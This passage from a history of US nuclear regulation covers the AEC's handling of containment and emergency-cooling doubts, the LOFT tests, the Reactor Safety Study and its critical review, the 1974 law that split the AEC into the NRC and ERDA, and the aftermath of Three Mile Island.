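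In this passage, Hendrie argued from what a change would do to the industry and to decisions the AEC had already made. He did not claim that Hanauer was wrong about safety. He was probably right that a ban on new plants would lead people to ask about the old ones, and a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power might have had the same worry. But such a regulator would have found it harder to treat the industry's survival as a reason to leave a safety rule unchanged.

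The AEC did not adopt the ban. After the memos drew attention in Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* responded to Hanauer's concerns, and the agency went on licensing such plants. The exchange became news again in 2011, after three reactors with General Electric's earliest version of the design, the Mark I, melted down at Fukushima in Japan. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 reactors in the United States with a suppression pool, 23 of them with the Mark I, and nine more that used ice instead. The Fukushima cores melted after a long loss of power, while Hanauer was writing about steam that avoids the pool after a pipe break, so the accident does not settle his argument. It did show that a small containment leaves little room for error once a core has melted.

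### What LOFT found

The LOFT reactor went through its first loss of coolant with a nuclear core in December 1978, seven years later than Phillips had planned. The emergency cooling worked, and the cladding reached only about 1,000°F, far below the 2,200°F limit. Some water returned to the core sooner than the computer programs had predicted. In a second test in May 1979, at higher power, the temperature peaked at about 1,200°F.

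These results supported the AEC's engineers, who had argued that their assumptions were cautious and that the semiscale model exaggerated the problem. LOFT was also much smaller than a large commercial reactor, producing about one-sixtieth as much heat with a core less than half as tall. But it had real nuclear fuel and a far more realistic cooling system than the nine-inch model, so its results were much better evidence.

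The critics were right that the AEC lacked this evidence in 1971. Rosen, Lauben and the Oak Ridge group objected to how confident the agency was, and a successful test seven years later did not mean that confidence had been justified. By the end of 1978 about seventy power reactors were operating in the United States, and utilities had built nearly all of them before anyone could compare the calculations with a loss of coolant in a nuclear core.

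## The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In 1972, during the hearing on emergency cooling, the AEC began the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, its first serious attempt since 1965 to calculate how likely a reactor accident was. The AEC published a draft in August 1974, and the NRC issued the final report in October 1975, nine months after it took over the AEC's safety work.

### Why the AEC wanted a probability

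Critics were still quoting WASH-740's estimate of 3,400 deaths, and the AEC could not credibly say how likely such an accident was. Dixy Lee Ray later called the 1957 study an "albatross around our necks." Wellock describes other pressures on the AEC in 1970 and 1971. A new law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC left the worst reactor accidents out of these assessments because it put their probability at about one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for that figure, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards.

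The Joint Committee wanted a study too. Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the committee, suggested that it ask the AEC how likely severe accidents were and how much harm they could do. Other congressional committees were starting to challenge the Joint Committee's control of nuclear policy, and a study would let it hold hearings and propose bills of its own.

Most of the AEC's leaders expected favorable results. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740," according to a staff member's notes from the time. It was the third accident study meant to inform a decision about insurance. In August 1972, the AEC's chairman told the Joint Committee that it would help the agency decide what to recommend about Price-Anderson, according to a 1979 NRC policy statement.

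The AEC wanted an outsider in charge, so it hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as a part-time consultant. Levine ran the project from day to day. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), about sixty people worked on the project over three years, and it cost about $4 million. Roughly ten were AEC employees, mostly safety specialists on loan from the regulatory staff. The others came from universities, companies such as Boeing, and laboratories including Oak Ridge and Sandia. Stephen Hanauer, who helped plan the work, was not sure the agency was ready and wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

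Commissioner Ramey remembered the 1964-65 update and did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he joked in January 1973. But Ramey also saw how the study could help with public relations. He added a section comparing reactors with familiar risks such as cars and airplanes, an approach the engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed in 1969 to win over the public.

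That spring Myron Cherry, the intervenors' lawyer in the emergency cooling hearing, threatened to sue for the WASH-740 update. The AEC's leaders concluded that they would have to release it, which made a new study look more useful. In May Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a meltdown with serious health effects had a one in a million chance. Ramey then agreed that the study could cover consequences as well as probabilities. Wellock thinks Rasmussen's estimate rested more on judgment than on method, because the team had done little of its detailed analysis by then. In September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, although it was almost a year from publication.

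### How event trees and fault trees work

No commercial reactor of the kind the study covered had ever melted down, so nobody could measure the chance of a meltdown directly. Rasmussen's team broke the accident into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the estimates.

An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next. If a large pipe breaks, for example, the outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, the emergency cooling works, the systems that remove radioactivity from the air work, and the containment holds. Each can succeed or fail, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. Some of these paths are impossible because none of the other systems can run without power, and removing them cuts the number by about half.

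A fault tree works backward from the failure of a system to its possible causes. In an example from the report, the safety systems need alternating current to run their equipment and direct current to control it. Losing either one disables them, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. But the plant loses its alternating current only if both the outside grid and its own diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The team continued in this way until it reached parts that had failure records, such as pumps and valves. Reactors had too short a history to supply most of the failure rates, so the team took many of them from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants.

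A small example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the air also fail one time in 100. If nothing connects these failures, the chance of all three in a year is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

Now suppose the cooling and the sprays share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000. Each system still fails one time in 100 overall, and the power supply causes only a tenth of those failures. But when the power fails, both systems fail together. The chance of losing both is 0.001 from the power supply plus about 0.00008 from separate faults, or 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if the systems failed independently. The chance of the whole accident rises to about one in 925,000, almost eleven times the earlier figure.

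Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure, and ignoring it had made earlier estimates far too low. General Electric had once estimated that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when needed. Hanauer called that "nonsense." At a reactor in West Germany, a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the relays meant to shut it down. Rasmussen's team searched extensively for shared causes and called them the most uncertain part of its work. It reported that its estimates for whole systems were close to actual failure rates where records existed.

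### What the study found

The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report put it at about one in 20,000. At the final report's rate, the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980 would have a one in 200 chance of a meltdown among them each year, and about a 14 percent chance of at least one over 30 years.

These numbers surprised the AEC's experts, who had long treated a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The causes were also unexpected. The AEC had spent two years arguing about the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that smaller leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

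The team's estimates of harm were much more reassuring. It calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population, and found that a meltdown would most likely cause less than one death and less than $1 million in damage outside the plant.

| Event | Chance per year for one reactor | Chance per year for 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core meltdown | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
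| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

*Main estimates in the final Reactor Safety Study. Early deaths are those within about a year of the accident.*

By these figures, only about one meltdown in 150 would kill ten or more people within a year. The results differed from WASH-740's mainly because the new study accounted for how rarely a large release, bad weather and a large population downwind would coincide. Its worst accident, with 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion in damage, was about as deadly as the one in WASH-740, but the team gave it a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

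The report opened with a twelve-page executive summary, which grew out of the section Ramey had added. It compared 100 reactors with other hazards and said that non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. Fires killed 100 or more people about once every seven years, and airplane crashes about once every two. The summary estimated that a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. It put one person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident.

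The team did state some limits. It had analyzed only two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to all 100. It thought this probably overstated the risk, because newer plants had to meet stricter rules. It found no convincing way to estimate the chance of sabotage. It also wrote that society, not the study group, should judge how much risk was acceptable.

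### What the reviewers said about the numbers

The AEC invited comments on the draft and received about ninety letters. A group from the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, was already studying reactor safety with money from the AEC and the National Science Foundation. It published its findings in April 1975, and *Nuclear reactor safety*, in Physics Today, summarized them. The group had not set out to review Rasmussen's work, and it saw no reason for serious short-term concern about reactors. It thought the draft's method could help engineers compare designs or accidents, but it had no confidence in the absolute probabilities. It also estimated substantially larger long-term harm than the draft had, starting from the same releases and the same basic data on radiation.

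The Union of Concerned Scientists published its own review of the study, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that had taken on much of the oversight of nuclear power, objected that people had used the study to help pass an extension of Price-Anderson, as if it had settled whether reactors were safe. At his urging, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, the physicist who had led the American Physical Society's study.

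Lewis's group of seven had a wide range of views. It included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the AEC's safety work, as well as Herbert Kouts, who had run the AEC's reactor safety research, and a member from the electric utilities' research institute. In September 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and considered event trees and fault trees sound. But it found serious faults in how Rasmussen's team had used them. The team had too little data, had sometimes used the wrong statistical methods, and had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed.

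A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed why the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown could be either too low or too high. The fire disabled many backup systems at once, and underestimating such shared causes of failure makes an estimate too low. But the operators improvised and kept the fuel cool, and giving almost no credit for such ingenuity, as the study did, makes an estimate too high. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study greatly understated the uncertainty.

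Rasmussen's team had said its probabilities might be wrong by about a factor of five either way. Operating experience could not support that precision. The team counted about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a meltdown is below about one in 67 per reactor-year. The study's figure was about 300 times lower, a difference that depended entirely on calculation. Von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure so far below what experience could confirm.

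EPRI, the utilities' research institute, disagreed with the rest of the group's findings on one important point. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, it argued that the study's results were most likely "quite pessimistic" and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. EPRI may have been right about the direction of the error, but setting such a precise limit for events that had never happened would have required better data than Lewis's group thought anyone had.

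### What was wrong with the summary

The executive summary had problems that better data would not have solved. Its main comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained that there were no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other disasters. This was a fair reason to leave cancer out of the graphs, but the omission made them a poor guide to the total harm from a reactor accident, since radiation can cause cancer decades later.

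The summary discussed cancer but made the toll look small. For an accident with a one in a million chance, it gave 170 extra cancers a year, compared with the 17,000 that would normally occur among the ten million people exposed. Since most of the extra cases would appear over a few decades, the total would run to several thousand. For the worst accident, the summary gave the 3,300 early deaths but no total for cancer. Edwards, in *All About Meltdowns*, a page from a Canadian campaign against nuclear power, quotes the study's figure as 45,000 fatal cancers over fifty years, which means the summary left out almost all of the deaths in the worst case. This figure is unrelated to the 45,000 deaths in the WASH-740 update.

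The summary also compared rates for fires and airplane crashes, which came mostly from records of actual deaths, with rates for reactors, which came from calculations about accidents nobody had seen. The notes under the graphs gave a margin of error, but it was the one Lewis's group considered far too small.

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the summary was "a poor description of the contents of the report" and had encouraged people to misuse it. Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it did not belong in the report. The full report was so hard to follow that reviewers could not easily trace a calculation from beginning to end, so it was little help to anyone who wanted to check the summary. Lewis and colleagues also found that Rasmussen's team had evaded or ignored some good criticisms of the draft.

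### The NRC takes back its endorsement

In October 1975 the NRC had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work," and its press release repeated the comparisons from the executive summary. On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of that summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The staff could send out copies only with the Lewis report attached, and had to find out which earlier licensing decisions had relied on the study. Joseph Hendrie, by then the NRC's chairman, sent the statement to Congress. In 1972 he had warned that banning a type of containment could end nuclear power.

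The NRC kept the method. It told its staff to use event trees and fault trees more widely, mainly to compare designs and rank possible accidents, but to avoid using absolute probabilities without adequate data. This distinction was easy to miss in public discussion. Five days later, in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had "essentially been demolished." John Taylor of Westinghouse said the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement. Lewis said his review did not show that reactors were more dangerous than people had thought, only that "we're not as clear" about their safety.

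Kendall was right that the study could no longer be used as proof of safety, but the review gave no evidence that the true risk was higher. Taylor was right about the method but wrong about the summary and the overall estimate, which had mattered most in public debate.

### What the AEC's sponsorship did

Kendall said on the same program that the AEC had badly needed a report saying reactors were safe. "And that's what they got," he said. Neither he nor Udall accused Rasmussen of dishonesty, but Udall said some letters and statements from AEC officials suggested they had wanted a favorable answer.

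The AEC's influence is clearest in the report's presentation. A commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power added the comparison with everyday risks, which became the part that was most widely read and that reviewers criticized most. Rasmussen's team wrote that it had received no direction from the AEC beyond a general charter. That claim is hard to reconcile with Wellock's account, in which Ramey "micromanaged" parts of the study and staff assignments until mid-1973.

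The AEC's influence on the calculations is less obvious. The AEC published a meltdown probability in the draft that was more than fifty times higher than its experts had assumed, which an agency that wanted only reassurance would not have welcomed. Many of the technical faults also have ordinary explanations, since there was little data and nobody had tried such an analysis on a whole reactor before. Sponsorship may still have made the team too confident. Rasmussen had predicted a favorable result before doing most of the work, and people who get the answer they expect may not look as hard for mistakes.

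The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so the AEC's dual mandate cannot explain why the NRC praised the report in 1975. Some people had moved from the AEC to the NRC, and Udall thought the NRC "had a hard time breaking away from that old history." The NRC changed its position only after outside scientists had criticized the study and a member of Congress had asked for a review.

Those critics could do this because the AEC and then the NRC had published the study. Ten years after the AEC withheld the WASH-740 update, anyone could read the assumptions behind the Reactor Safety Study and argue with them, although the study was harder to follow than it should have been. Publication made a public correction possible, but the misleading summary influenced people for more than three years first.

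Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to the small leaks and human errors that the Reactor Safety Study had identified as important. The agency began to act on those findings after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. It now gives the kind of analysis used in the study, which it calls probabilistic risk assessment, a major role in regulation. In April 1989 the NRC published a draft of a new study, covering five plants, to update Rasmussen's work, and this time the Commission itself asked for a peer review of the methods and conclusions.

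## How Congress split the agency in 1974

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, two months after the AEC published its draft of the Reactor Safety Study. The law abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which both opened on January 19, 1975. *Atomic Fission*, by Wellock and Boyle (2025), is the first detailed history of the law's passage. Wellock is the NRC's historian, and Eric Boyle is chief historian of the Department of Energy, which absorbed ERDA in October 1977.

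Critics of the AEC wanted to split it to end its conflict of interest, while the White House mainly wanted a single agency to run federal energy research. The energy crisis got Congress to act on the bill, but the critics had more influence on the powers Congress gave the NRC.

### Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

In 1971 the AEC lost a lawsuit over how it applied the National Environmental Policy Act, which since January 1970 had required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC had applied the law narrowly. Its licensing boards would not consider environmental questions other than radiation unless someone at the hearing raised them, and its staff would rely on other agencies' standards for harms such as the discharge of hot water. The AEC also barred these questions from any hearing it had announced before March 1971, partly because it feared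 power shortages.

Opponents of two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, sued the AEC. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them, and Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The court also rejected the AEC's argument that a possible power shortage justified putting off environmental reviews. The AEC now had to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental costs and benefits and compare the plant with the alternatives. The ruling affected nearly every reactor in the country, including those already under construction, but it did not address the AEC's dual mandate.

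James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, became chairman a few weeks later and decided not to appeal. Walker recounts that in October 1971 Schlesinger told a nuclear industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He said the agency's job was to be "a referee serving the public interest." In 1972 he merged seven regulatory divisions into three directorates and put John O'Leary, a former director of the Bureau of Mines, in charge of licensing.

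The regulatory staff grew from 540 in 1971 to about 1,400 in 1974, but the commissioners still ran the reactor development program, and the 1954 Act still required them to encourage nuclear power. A later chairman could have reversed much of what Schlesinger did, just as the commissioners could have reversed their 1961 decision to have the regulators report directly to them.

### Nixon's plans for energy

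President Richard Nixon's first reorganization plan would not have split the AEC. In January 1971 he proposed merging seven departments into four, including a Department of Natural Resources. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote in its report on the 1974 bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), that this department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would have kept its laboratories, name and regulatory work. Congress held hearings but took no further action.

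Nixon first proposed the split on June 29, 1973, as part of a plan for three new bodies: a department of energy and natural resources; ERDA, which would combine the AEC's laboratories with most federal research on coal, oil and other fuels; and a Nuclear Energy Commission, which would take over the AEC's licensing work. He also announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research program.

The Senate committee attributed the difference between the two plans to a growing belief that energy research was important and a wish to use the AEC's existing facilities. The AEC had by far the largest research organization in the field. If an energy agency were built around it, the regulators would work for an administrator whose main job was to develop new technology, so the energy plan gave the White House a practical reason to separate them. Criticism of the AEC probably mattered too, because the national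 hearing on emergency cooling had taken place between the two proposals, but the sources do not show how much weight Nixon's advisers gave it.

The plan became urgent when Arab producers began an oil embargo against the United States in October 1973. On November 7 Nixon asked Congress in a televised speech to consider ERDA separately from the more controversial proposed department. Supporters introduced matching bills, H.R. 11510 in the House and S. 2744 in the Senate, to create ERDA and the new nuclear commission.

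### How much weight each motive had

The White House put energy research first. Roy Ash, budget director under Nixon and then Ford, summarized the finished bill for Ford in a memo of October 10, 1974, included in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). He began with the need to bring scattered research programs together. He listed the separation of promotion from regulation as another major purpose and called it "a reform long sought by many groups," without saying whether he agreed. The remaining purpose he listed was a new council to coordinate energy policy. The Federal Energy Administration, a new agency dealing with fuel supplies, recommended that Ford sign the bill and gave only one reason, that it supported central management of energy research.

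The AEC's lawyers also seem to have seen the bill mainly as an energy measure. According to an AEC *Memorandum for the Record* (1974), the general counsel, Marcus Rowden, told the commissioners on February 20, 1974, that a Senate committee planned to ask about reactor safety and licensing, and said it was unclear why.

The senators gave regulation much more attention. Their committee's report has about nine pages on the case for ERDA and seven on the case for a new regulator. It describes the separation as a response to "growing criticism" that the AEC's two roles were in basic conflict. Outside Washington, some people saw the law mainly as a safety reform. In September, the Texas Observer (1974) wrote that critics had for years accused the AEC of promoting nuclear power and withholding information that cast doubt on its safety, and that Congress had finally decided to act.

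The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) opens with a statement of purpose that explains at some length why the country needed an energy research agency, but says only that separating the AEC's licensing work from its other functions was "in the public interest." The statement does not mention a conflict of interest, so members of Congress could vote for the split without agreeing that the AEC had done anything wrong.

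### The House and Senate bills

Chet Holifield sponsored the House bill and chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, which handled it. He had long pushed the AEC to build more reactors. His bill would abolish the agency but keep its laboratories and its breeder reactor program together inside a larger and better funded organization. The House passed the bill in December 1973.

The administration's bill would have changed the regulatory side very little. According to the Senate committee, it would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and kept the regulatory staff as it was. The sitting commissioners would have moved to the new body without another Senate vote.

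Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, who chaired the Senate subcommittee handling S. 2744, was more willing to listen to the AEC's opponents. In December 1973 he heard from Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, as well as the president of Westinghouse's power systems company, the head of the National Coal Association, and former commissioner James Ramey. In March he called Anthony Roisman, a lawyer for citizens' groups, and Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer who had warned that terrorists could make weapons from stolen plutonium. Rowden had told the commissioners that many of the March witnesses appeared hostile to the AEC.

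Most witnesses supported the reorganization. The AEC did too, and it later recommended that Ford sign the law abolishing the agency. Environmental groups and opponents of individual plants worried that ERDA would favor nuclear power over other kinds of energy and that the new regulator would be too weak. Ribicoff's committee called the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, back on March 13 to respond to these concerns.

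The critics had good reason to worry about ERDA. By the Senate committee's figures, the AEC would supply about 90 percent of ERDA's $4.2 billion budget for fiscal 1975 and 84 percent of its permanent staff. About 85,000 contractor employees would come with the AEC's facilities. Nuclear fission was to get 40 percent of the government's civilian energy research money that year, and almost two-thirds of that was for the breeder.

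The committee described the AEC's regulators as "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. In fiscal 1974 they received $54 million, or 14 percent of what the AEC spent on civilian reactor development and regulation together, up from under 4 percent in 1969. Over those five years their budget grew sixfold, while the number of plants running, planned or under construction rose from 104 to 247. The committee's complaint therefore fits the AEC of the 1960s better than the agency Schlesinger left. Its stronger argument was about the future, because the AEC expected the country to go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000.

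The senators were as worried about theft as about accidents. Reprocessing spent fuel would put large amounts of plutonium into commercial use, and the AEC conceded that skilled terrorists could make a bomb with 44 pounds of it. An internal AEC study had found the existing protection "entirely inadequate," partly because reactor safety got more attention. The committee therefore wanted a separate office for the security of nuclear materials, equal in rank to the one for reactors.

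The bill also gave the regulators their own research staff, removed the single director who stood between them and the commissioners, and required the new commission to provide technical studies to citizens' groups in licensing cases. To protect nonnuclear energy programs, it guaranteed each of ERDA's five civilian programs at least 7 percent of the civilian budget unless Congress set a separate policy for nonnuclear research. Four of the five were nonnuclear, so together they would have received at least 28 percent. The subcommittee approved the bill 5 to 0 in April 1974, and the full committee approved it 10 to 0 in May.

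### What Congress dropped

The Senate passed its version in August, and a conference committee reconciled it with the House bill. Several of the Ribicoff committee's additions were missing or weaker in the final law.

| Subject | Senate committee's bill, June 1974 | Final Act, October 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for citizens' groups in licensing cases | Existing technical reports, and new studies on reasonable request | No provision |
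| Failure to report a safety defect | Civil and criminal penalties | Civil penalty only |
| First public notice of a serious incident | Within 5 days | Within 15 days |
| Commissioners' expertise | Reactor safety, health and environmental science | No technical requirement |
| Management of the regulatory offices | Directors report straight to the commissioners | An executive director, who cannot block the directors' access |
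| Money for nonnuclear energy | At least 7 percent of the civilian budget for each program | No minimum |

*Some differences between the bill that the Senate committee approved and the law that Ford signed.*

The help for citizens' groups was probably the most important loss. The AEC's opponents had relied heavily on the agency's documents in the emergency cooling hearing. The Senate committee would have given such groups a right to ask for studies and to appeal if the regulator refused. Without that right, they could still request existing documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but they could not use that law to make the NRC study a question it had not already examined.

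Congress reached a sensible compromise on the NRC's management. The commission could appoint an executive director to coordinate its large offices, but the law protected each office head's right to go straight to the commissioners. That right mattered because the AEC's commissioners had sometimes learned of their experts' doubts very late.

### The new regulator and its powers

Like the AEC, the NRC has five commissioners who serve five-year terms, but no more than three may belong to the same party. The President can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office, but can make another commissioner chairman at any time. Each commissioner has a right to all information relevant to the job. This right might have helped the AEC's commissioners with the WASH-740 update, but only if they had known what to ask for.

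Congress also created three offices by law, so the commissioners could not abolish them on their own. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation licenses reactors and reviews their safety. The Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards does the same for fuel plants and other facilities that handle nuclear material, and works to prevent theft and sabotage.

The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research allowed the NRC to choose and fund its own safety research, which the AEC's regulators could not do. The NRC still had to rely on outside laboratories, most of which went to ERDA. Congress required ERDA to cooperate, give the NRC access to its facilities and do the research the NRC requested, for a fee. The law described the purpose of this work as "confirmatory assessment," meaning that the NRC would check the safety of designs that companies and ERDA developed.

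The Senate committee had expected the new regulator's operating budget to rise from $54 million in fiscal 1974 to $125 million in fiscal 1975. Of the $125 million, $53 million was for safety research, which the AEC had paid for outside its regulatory budget. Excluding research, the expected increase was about a third.

The new reporting duties made it harder to keep bad news inside the agency. Every three months the NRC had to send Congress a list of "abnormal occurrences," which the law defined as unplanned events that the NRC considered significant for public health or safety. For each one it had to give the date, place, cause, likely consequences and steps taken to prevent another. Directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies had to tell the NRC immediately about defects that could create a substantial hazard. Congress also ordered its own auditors to review the NRC's work within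 five years.

These rules covered events and defects, so they would not have forced the AEC to publish the WASH-740 update, which studied a hypothetical accident. The NRC itself decided which events were significant, although a court could review its judgment.

Congress gave the NRC, which was supposed only to regulate, a part in planning the industry's growth. It told the agency to survey the country for "nuclear energy centers," sites big enough for groups of reactors and fuel plants, and allowed it to adopt policies that would encourage companies to build there. The survey and policies concerned where reactors should go, not how many the country should have.

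### What went to ERDA

ERDA took over all of the AEC's work except licensing and related regulation. Of the AEC's employees, 6,320 went to ERDA and 1,970 to the NRC. ERDA also received coal research and several energy centers from the Interior Department, solar heating and geothermal work from the National Science Foundation, and research on new kinds of car engines from the Environmental Protection Agency.

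A single administrator ran ERDA, with six assistant administrators for fossil energy, nuclear energy, solar and other advanced sources, conservation, environment and safety, and national security. Congress dropped the guaranteed budget shares but said it intended all possible energy sources to be developed, and named solar energy as one that might deserve priority. ERDA was not meant to be permanent in that form, and the President had until June 30, 1975, to recommend whether to create a full energy department.

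### What the Act left alone

The NRC began with the AEC's rules. Congress kept every existing license, permit and regulation in force until someone changed it, and let pending cases continue. The disputed criteria for emergency cooling therefore became NRC rules without another hearing. Congress also repealed the two sections of the 1954 Act that had established the AEC, but kept the statement of purpose that favored wide participation in peaceful atomic energy. The NRC had no power to run a development program, so that statement mattered less than it had for the AEC.

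ERDA took over the AEC's weapons and naval reactor divisions, and the NRC got no authority over the weapons plants. Military work was the largest single item in ERDA's planned budget, at about $1.5 billion. Congress asked ERDA and the Defense Department to study whether to move the military work elsewhere, but in the meantime ERDA both produced weapons and judged the safety of the plants that made them. Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that in recent years more than two-thirds of that department's budget has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including maintaining the stockpile and cleaning up old sites.

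Civilian reactors that ERDA built for its own research also stayed outside the licensing system. William Stratton, who chaired the ACRS, wrote to Holifield about this on May 13, 1974. He wanted outside safety reviews to be compulsory for any ERDA facility with a substantial amount of fission products or plutonium. He understood the House committee's report to mean that ERDA would get such a review only if its administrator asked for one.

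Stratton argued that an experimental reactor could raise as many safety questions as a commercial plant. It might also become the model for later plants, and ERDA could waste years on a design that regulators would then reject. He added that the AEC's regulatory staff already reviewed its development projects. If Congress did nothing, some government reactors might get less outside scrutiny after the split than before.

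Congress accepted part of this. The NRC would license new ERDA reactors that supplied electricity to a utility, or that ERDA otherwise ran to show that a design was ready for commercial use. It would also license some storage sites for highly radioactive waste. But Congress did not require outside review of ERDA's other reactors.

The Joint Committee outlasted the AEC, which it had been created to oversee, but it was losing control of nuclear policy. The bill to abolish the AEC went through the two Government Operations committees instead, although Joint Committee members still had influence there. The Joint Committee's membership lists include Holifield and Senator Henry Jackson, who also sat on Ribicoff's subcommittee (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). But ERDA now had to keep all "appropriate" committees fully informed, not just the Joint Committee.

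A law had created the Joint Committee, so changing its duties took another law. In late 1974 Congress passed a bill that required the committee's members to report to both houses each year. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802 Nuclear Energy Reports* (1974), officials told Ford that the bill was an internal matter for Congress. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, the same year ERDA became part of the Department of Energy.

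## What separation changed and what it did not

In January 1975 the NRC took over the AEC's duty to regulate nuclear power, but not its duty to promote it. If the AEC failed because Congress had given it both duties and they conflicted, the NRC should have done better. Its first serious test was the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity reached the public. The Reactor Safety Study had considered this combination of a small leak and human error a greater risk than the sudden break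 of a large pipe.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission noted that one purpose of the 1974 Act had been to separate the NRC from promotion, and quoted a sitting NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues." It also saw traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in key officials below the NRC's commissioners.

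That is good evidence that the split did not quickly change how people at the agency thought, unsurprisingly, since most of its first employees came from the AEC. It is weaker evidence that a promotional outlook caused the accident, because several of the investigators' other findings describe problems that any licensing agency could have.

The NRC called a safety problem "generic" if it applied to a number of plants, and the staff could then finish licensing an individual plant without solving it. Time's *Energy*, an article on the findings, noted that the utility had trained its operators to the NRC's standards, which the investigators considered "shallow." In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The NRC's large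 offices communicated poorly. The commissioners were unsure what their job was, and strict rules kept them from talking to some of their key staff about licensing cases.

An agency with a long queue of applications will tend to judge itself by how many reviews it completes, whether or not it has a legal duty to promote an industry. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners with a single administrator. In 1980, Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its chairman more power.

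The NRC did become stricter. It issued no new operating licenses for almost a year after the accident, then required better training, changes to control rooms and more inspectors at plants. In January 1984 it refused Commonwealth Edison a license to operate its Byron plant in Illinois. Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug* reported that the plant was nearly complete and had cost $3.7 billion, but that the NRC had "no confidence" in the quality control for some of the construction. The company reinspected the work, the licensing board reversed its decision later that year, and Byron began operating in 1985 after an expensive delay.

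### The Sandia siting study

Three Mile Island also made the NRC reconsider where utilities should build reactors. Congress called for a new siting policy in 1980, and the NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories to calculate how much a site's population and weather affected the harm from an accident. Like the WASH-740 update, Sandia's study estimated the consequences of a large radioactive release from a modern reactor, and in both cases the worst results did not appear in the main report.

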